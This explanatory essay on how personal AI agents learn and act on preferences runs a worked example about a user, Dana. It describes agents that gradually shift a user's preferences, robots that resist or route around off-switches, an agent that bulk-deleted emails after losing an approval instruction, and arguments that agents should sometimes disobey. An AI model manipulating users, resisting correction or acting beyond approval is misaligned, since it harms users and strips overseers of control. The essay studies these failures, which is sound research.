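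Developers have found more mundane problems with these ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing a chatbot for the public, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and seldom reward a clarifying question. The team decided not to train directly on such signals and used them only to help rank candidate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which used "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot, found that the signal sometimes penalised justified refusals. If Dana's agent learned from her approval alone, it might ask her fewer questions and turn down fewer bad requests.

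Nobody has yet shown that a system trained on real users' approval learned to change their lasting preferences. Shi and colleagues found that conversations with AI can shift stated preferences, and Williams and colleagues found that training on approval can teach a model to influence people, but no experiment has combined the two.

### Approval from the final standpoint

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that agents will influence preferences and propose limits on how they do it. One of these is reflective endorsement. At the end of a period, the person looks back on what happened, and their dissatisfaction D must not exceed a set tolerance ε:

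D(what happened; θ at the end) ≤ ε

One advantage of this rule is that an agent could encourage Dana to go to choir on an evening when she would rather go home, because by nine o'clock she is usually glad she went. The rule would also catch some of the harm that Sharma and colleagues found. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

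But the agent would pass the test after Dana's months of television. She now values television at 8, so she looks back on her evenings at home with satisfaction. The more completely an agent changes someone's preferences, the more easily it passes. Carroll and colleagues object to final reward for this reason, calling it "carte blanche" for influence.

Kanwal and Tran also forbid the agent to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This rule would stop it from telling Dana that the choir had cancelled a rehearsal when it hadn't, but the agent could still suggest a quiet evening without saying anything false.

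Their limit on the amount of influence would help her more. It compares her preferences with those she would have had under a baseline, such as having no agent, and caps both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. If her preference for choir falls from 5 to 1 and her preference for television rises from 2 to 8, the gap is 4 + 6 = 10, so any cap below 10 would forbid the change.

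However, a lasting change adds to the sum every week, whether or not it is good for her, so over two years a fixed limit could rule out a habit she is grateful for. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system, the baseline could be what a human tutor would have achieved. They don't specify how large the limits should be, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may do more harm.

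### Influence the user asked for

Suppose Dana asks her agent to help her make a habit of cooking on Tuesdays. It orders ingredients, suggests easy recipes and stops showing her takeaway menus that evening. Three months later, she values an evening of cooking at 6, up from 3. The agent has narrowed her options, helped her form a habit and changed a preference, and she is pleased with all of it. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to use a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.

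Both campaigns changed Dana, but she asked for help with cooking, knew what the agent was doing and could have told it to stop. She would have refused the television suggestions if the agent had told her in April where they were leading. A better test than reflective endorsement alone would therefore require her agreement beforehand as well as her approval afterwards.

That test would still forbid some good influence. Dana, for example, may have joined the choir only because a friend kept asking after she had said no. It seems reasonable to hold an agent to a stricter standard than a friend, since the agent can make far more suggestions and its developer may profit from some of them, but Dana would miss out on some good influence as a result.

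Earlier agreement can also restrict a person too much. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Either choice goes against one of her requests. The researchers suspect that no definition of the best action will resolve every case like this, but they are cautiously hopeful because people often help one another in acceptable ways without such a definition.

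An agent can at least keep the evidence a person would need to judge the change for herself. If it has saved what Dana said about choir in April and counted the evenings at home it has suggested since then, she can judge the change by more than her current tastes. She may still prefer television after looking at the record.

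## When should the agent act, ask or leave the matter alone?

Dana's four nights of dinners left her agent 88 per cent sure that she prefers takeaway. Suppose it is just as sure that she wants one tonight. If it orders and is right, the order is worth 10 to her. If it is wrong, the order costs her 40, because the restaurant gives no refunds and the fish she meant to cook will go off. A question costs her 1, for the interruption. The agent's options are worth:

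- Order without asking: 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = 4.0
- Ask, and order only if she says yes: 0.88 × 10 − 1 = 7.8
- Do nothing: 0

So it should ask. If p is the probability that she wants takeaway, ordering straight away is better only when the expected loss from a mistake is smaller than the cost of the question:

(1 − p) × 40 < 1

To order without asking, the agent would have to be more than 97.5 per cent sure that Dana wanted takeaway. If she could cancel the order, and the harm from a mistake were only 2, ordering straight away would be worth 8.56 and the agent should do it. If the chance that she wanted takeaway were below 10 per cent, asking would not be worth the interruption.

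Asking also gives some protection if the behavioural model is wrong. The 88 per cent figure was based on a β of 1. With β at 0.2, the same four nights give 60 per cent, so ordering would be worth −10 and asking 5. The agent should therefore ask at either value of β.

### LookOut and its two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. (In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the software can take the next step.) When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to look at their calendar or make an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, asked the user if it was between that threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was above both. Users could set both thresholds or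 rate the possible outcomes and let LookOut calculate the thresholds from their ratings.

The right thresholds depend on the circumstances. If Dana's phone buzzes during a choir rehearsal, the penalty for interrupting her with a question might be 5 instead of 1. Asking is then worth 3.8 and ordering 4.0, so the agent would order just because she was busy. It would usually do better to wait for the break. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with long messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when messages were long. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut apologised and withdrew rather than treating silence as approval.

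LookOut also did only part of a task when it lacked the information to finish it. If it couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Dana's agent could likewise fill a shopping basket and leave her to pay.

This method is weak because the agent also has to estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose it is 60 per cent sure that Dana wants to skip choir, and telling the choir she isn't coming would be worth 10 to her if that is right. If it is wrong, the message would do her 40 units of harm, but the agent estimates only 2. It will send the message without asking, at an average loss of 10. Dana could avoid some of these errors by setting the thresholds herself, but she would need different ones for different kinds of action.

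### Assistance games

In Horvitz's calculation, the user only answers questions. An assistance game also allows for the possibility that she chooses her actions to teach the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person values. Both know how probable each value of θ was at the start, but only the person knows the true value. The robot can earn a high reward only by helping the person, so it has a reason to find out what they want.

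Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not specify what a robot should do with the reward function it infers. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who likes coffee would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in an assistance game it would try to get coffee for the person. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as if the robot were not there, but behaving like that can be a poor way to teach a robot.

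In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Acting alone, they would make two staples, but a robot that inferred from this that they prefer staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Dana might do something similar in her agent's first week by changing a meal plan she would have accepted, to show the agent what she prefers.

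These games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method and reports that it gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, with over 10^400 possible goals. But even a set that large can leave out what a person wants. The theory also assumes that θ is fixed, so it does not cover an agent that changes what Dana wants.

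### Why uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to show when this reason disappears. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person and switching off is worth 0, but the robot is unsure of U. If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

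E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative. For Dana's dinner it is 8.8 − 4.0 = 4.8, so the agent should ask as long as the question costs her less than that. It has a reason to let her stop it because her decision is evidence about U. If it had no doubt that she wanted takeaway, it would gain nothing by waiting.

This reason to wait is weaker when the user makes mistakes. Suppose Dana presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. At 88 per cent confidence, waiting is still worth 7.44, before any deduction for asking the question, compared with 4.0 for ordering. At 99 per cent, waiting is worth 8.87 and ordering 9.5, so the agent would order without asking her. Acting without the user's approval is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should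 not let the child switch it off.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × r − |μ| × P(correction)

where r is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and P(correction) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, and random decisions by the person make it less so. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

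An agent that doubted everything would be of little use, so designers can't solve the problem that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent is too sure

The main objection is that this reason to defer depends on the agent's model of the person being right. An agent that is 98 per cent sure what Dana wants for dinner will order it without asking. If agents that confident are right only 60 per cent of the time, the order leaves her 10 worse off on average, and overconfidence has kept the agent from asking when it should have.

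*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot whose reward function has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. In half of the cases with an error, the robot counts a loss of 50 as a gain of 54 and ignores any order to stop. An off switch makes no difference in these cases because the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. Averaged over all cases, the person loses 2.5 from this behaviour. Nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, so the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

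Carey then considers a robot whose program forces it to shut down when told to. The person can now gain 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty version takes it and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for shutting down still fails if avoiding the switch brings a tiny benefit.

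Dana's agent could have this kind of fault if its model treated all high arousal as distress. When she told it to leave her Thursdays alone, it might conclude that she was wrong about what was good for her.

A related worry about very capable agents is what alignment researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. Such an agent might work out that it could learn everything about a person by watching them, and that it would then have no reason to defer. It might therefore resist correction even before it has learned everything. That would matter less if it were going to learn the right values, but a wrong starting assumption can survive any amount of evidence, as with Dana's present bias.

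*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a robot knows things the person doesn't, it sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Dana might stop her agent from changing a ticket because she hasn't heard that her train is cancelled. In that case the agent can tell her. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that deference can also fail when the game is repeated or giving feedback takes effort, and both conditions apply to a personal agent.

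### Replies to the objection

Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is the agent's starting assumptions, not the idea of uncertainty. They say an agent should give some probability to every set of values the person might have and never become completely certain. Carey answers that reasoning about all possible values would take far too much computation, so any real system will use shortcuts that may be wrong. He would rather rely on one small, carefully checked component that obeys a stop command.

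Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that when a person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with the right model can do better by inferring what the person wants than by always obeying, though this requires it to disobey sometimes. A robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant things. They recommend richer models and, for now, systems that err towards obedience.

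Milli and colleagues also propose that a robot should obey an early order it can't explain, and treat the order as a sign that its model lacks something. Suppose Dana's agent considers only price and time, and offers her a two-hour journey for 55. She tells it to book a three-hour journey for 60, because that train leaves after choir. Her choice is both slower and more expensive, so no value of w in the fare formula can make it the better one. An agent that relied on the formula would refuse, but one that followed the proposal would book the train she asked for.

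A third reply concerns how an agent interprets correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, a block at the side suits either shape, and a block on top suits only the shape the person doesn't want. The person therefore places a block at the side. If b is the robot's earlier probability for the right shape, ordinary inference raises it to at most

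2b / (1 + b)

With b at 0.3, this gives 0.46, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds, the person can't stop it from finishing that shape.

A robot does better if it treats the move as a deliberate signal. It infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion. This method could fail if the person wasn't trying to signal anything, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it still gives people more control. Their proof covers problems in which a single move can reveal the goal, and Dana's evenings are usually more complicated.

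### Five practical methods

Developers can use these ideas without solving an assistance game. The following methods address different failures, and all take some of Dana's time, privacy or convenience.

| Method | Failures it can reduce | Main cost to Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen for future use | Misread signals and wrong inferences | Answering, and having the answers stored |
| User control of data sources and ratings | Misread signals and over-optimisation | Regular feedback on private matters |
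| A profile she can read and correct | Misread signals and wrong inferences | Checking what the agent has written about her |
| Confirmation of costly or irreversible acts | Harm from any wrong estimate, including over-optimisation | Interruptions |
| Instructions as limits | Following the wrong preference, over-optimisation and unwanted influence | Worse results when an instruction is badly worded |

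### Questions with a later use

Suppose knowing Dana's favourite seat would add 0.05 to the value of each journey, and asking would subtract 0.15 once. The gain from one journey is too small to justify asking, so an agent that considers only the current task will never ask. Over four journeys, though, the answer would add 0.20, which is more than asking would subtract.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, built an agent that takes these later uses into account. It adds up the expected gain from an answer over future tasks, then subtracts the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing the information. They tested it on 180 simulated users, each with 27 personal attributes, about half of which were hidden at the start. The agents did ten tasks per user, such as booking travel, choosing restaurants and arranging meetings.

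| Questions the agent asked | Average number | Task score | Score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Everything it didn't know | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Whatever a language model thought most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Those worth asking for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Those worth asking for future tasks | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Those worth asking, given perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

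Asking about everything gave better task results than asking nothing, but a worse overall score. The size of that gap depends on how heavily the researchers penalised each question. The language model chose its questions poorly, asking about every hidden attribute that had no effect on any task.

The new method's small lead over asking questions for the current task could be due to chance. The evidence for the new method is stronger across 20 tasks. About a third of the preferences worth asking about were like Dana's seat, useful only because the agent could apply them repeatedly. The new method learned 80 per cent of these, compared with 5 per cent for the current-task method. Among users who had such preferences, the new method scored 0.26 higher overall, a statistically significant difference.

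The new method still asked too many questions. An agent with perfect foresight would have learned only 45 per cent of those preferences, and 39 per cent of the method's questions in the ten-task test turned out to be useless. Predicting which tasks each user would need didn't help, since the method did just as well when it assumed that all kinds of task were equally likely.

The simulated users gave exact answers and never changed their minds. Dana might say on Sunday that she doesn't mind early trains and regret it on Tuesday, but the agent would still apply her stored answer to every later booking. It could reduce this risk by saving the date with each answer and asking again after a while. The wording and timing of a question can also affect the answer. If the agent asks Dana at six on a Thursday whether she would rather stay in, the question itself may persuade her to.

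### Letting the user control what the agent sees

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, propose "cooperative observation", in which users decide which data sources an agent can read and judge how well it uses them. If the agent helps, the user may connect another source. If it makes mistakes or asks for too much, the user can correct it or disconnect a source. Talebirad and colleagues call an expansion of access "extractive" if the agent gains data or is used more without a benefit that the person would recognise on reflection.

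They express the value of access as a limit:

I(user's state; agent's action) ≤ I(user's state; agent's records)

I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The agent's actions can't reflect more about Dana than its records contain, however good its model is. More data raises this limit but doesn't guarantee better help. Dana could share her sleep data, which may help explain her takeaways, and withhold the stress score that the agent keeps misreading.

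The framework also separates a user's immediate rating from their later judgement of whether an action was good for them. An agent that learned only from Dana's relief at six on a Thursday might start cancelling choir. If it also asked her on Sunday how the week had gone, it would be more likely to notice that she missed singing. But even a later rating can mislead if the agent has already changed what she wants.

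The evidence so far comes from one author, who used a prototype called Organizm for six months. The author kept a log on 9 days in February and 30 in June, and gradually gave the system access to a calendar, a list of deadlines and financial information. Corrections changed later plans. For example, the author pointed out a regular expense that the system had left out of its cost estimates. Talebirad and colleagues acknowledge that a single case can't show why the logging increased or whether other people would do the same. Keeping a log almost every day would also be hard for someone who comes home too tired to cook.

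Disconnecting a source should also remove what the agent has derived from it. If Dana withdraws her sleep data but the agent keeps a note that she is "often exhausted", the agent still has much of what she wanted to take back. Talebirad and colleagues argue that a withdrawal should also cover summaries, backups and pending actions. They also point out that a user can't consent on behalf of other people whom a camera or microphone records.

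### Profiles that the user can correct

An editable profile lets Dana replace "values convenience" with "often too tired to cook". This could help a lot, because agents in the AdaptArena tests did far better with a correct profile than with one reconstructed from browsing records. But the researchers supplied the correct profile, so the tests don't show how accurate a busy person would make their own profile by editing it.

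Organizm stores its memory as ordinary files, with short index files that summarise each folder's contents. The user can open, change or delete any of them. The prototype's first user was one of its authors, who probably had more patience for managing these files than most people.

Dana doesn't need to check every entry. The agent could show her one when it is about to affect a decision, with a message such as "I'm looking at faster trains because I think you dislike long journeys". She could then correct the entry before it affected the decision. If she shared the screen with a colleague or partner, though, the message might reveal more than she wanted.

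An editable profile gives less protection against influence, because after months of television Dana might read "prefers quiet evenings" and agree with it.

### Confirmation, and what happens when people stop reading

With questions costing 1, the act-or-ask rule tells the agent to confirm an action whenever its expected loss from a mistake is above 1:

| Action | Chance that Dana wants it | Cost if she doesn't | Expected loss | What to do |
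|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder washing-up liquid | 95% | 2 | 0.1 | Act |
| Order a takeaway she can't cancel | 88% | 40 | 4.8 | Ask |
| Give up her place in the choir | 99% | 500 | 5 | Ask |

An agent may need permission for an irreversible act even when it is nearly certain of what the user wants. In weighing the possible harm, it should include harm that isn't financial and harm to other people. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who has told an agent to buy an investment. By the time the agent acts, the purchase would take the user past a risk limit they had chosen. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent pause and ask before buying.

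When an agent asks for approval too often, people can stop reading the requests. In a 2010 experiment, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed consent requests to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a request looked like an ordinary software licence, the more readily people accepted it, which suggests that they had got used to accepting such licences without reading them. An AI agent that asked for approval twenty times a day could create the same habit, though the requests in the experiment didn't come from AI agents.

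Suppose Dana reads a fraction r of the requests and approves the rest without looking. For the takeaway, the advantage of asking over ordering straight away is

4.8 × r − 1

Asking is better than not asking by 3.8 if she reads every request, but worse if she reads fewer than about 21 per cent of them, because the requests then take up her time and stop few mistakes. Unnecessary requests about washing-up liquid could therefore make the important ones less effective if they lead her to read fewer requests.

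Wu and colleagues propose an index that takes this burden into account:

index = U − λP

U is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, P is the effort of supervising it, and λ is the weight given to that effort. The index rightly penalises an agent for asking too often. But if U leaves out rare, serious mistakes, a developer could raise the index by removing a useful confirmation.

The agent also shouldn't be able to lose or reinterpret the rule. Talebirad and colleagues cite an OpenClaw agent that deleted emails in bulk. The user had told it to get approval first, but the system dropped this instruction when it condensed its working memory. A separate program that blocked deletions until the user approved them would have prevented this even after the instruction was lost. Such a program is similar to the small component Carey proposes, which doesn't depend on the agent's model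 of the person.

### Instructions as limits

Dana's request for the cheapest fare is evidence of what she wants, and it can also limit what the agent may do without asking her again.

An agent penalised for disobedience will still disobey if it expects to gain more than the penalty. Suppose the agent subtracts 20 from the value of any plan that breaks an instruction, and wrongly estimates that Dana would pay 20 to save an hour. The fast train saves three hours, worth 60 by this estimate, and costs 25 more. The agent expects a gain of 35, which exceeds the penalty, so it buys the more expensive ticket. A larger penalty would stop it this time, but a larger error in its estimate could outweigh that penalty too.

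Under a stricter method, the agent checks the instruction first and uses inferred preferences only to choose among the options that comply. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses this kind of ordering for more serious risks. It proves that no single reward can guarantee all the properties of a correctable agent, and ranks separate rewards so that safety always comes before the task. If Dana's agent put her instructions first in the same way, no estimate of w could make it buy the fast ticket without her approval. It could still pick whichever of two equally cheap trains gets her home before choir.

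The drawback is that people word instructions badly. Taken literally, "the cheapest fare" means the fifteen-hour journey that costs 5. But the agent can still suggest options that the instruction doesn't allow it to buy. It can tell Dana that the cheapest journey takes fifteen hours and that a five-hour one costs 30. If she agrees to the faster journey, she has changed the instruction herself. She only has to answer one question, and she is likely to find it worth answering. When the agent must apply a limit without asking her, a number is easier to enforce than a word, as the price caps in the flight study showed.

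Limits also help when Dana's preferences conflict, because she can decide in advance which one the agent should follow. She might let it remind her once about the vegetables in her fridge, but require it to order the takeaway if she asks again. This rule wouldn't show that her request at ten at night is wiser than her plan at breakfast, but the agent would no longer have to choose between them by itself.

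Some limits should cover suggestions as well as actions. When the agent kept suggesting television for Dana's evenings, it bought nothing and so broke no spending rule, and she could have refused every time. She could prevent such suggestions by telling the agent not to propose alternatives to choir. Then, if her stress score is high again next Thursday, the agent won't book an alternative or ask her about one.
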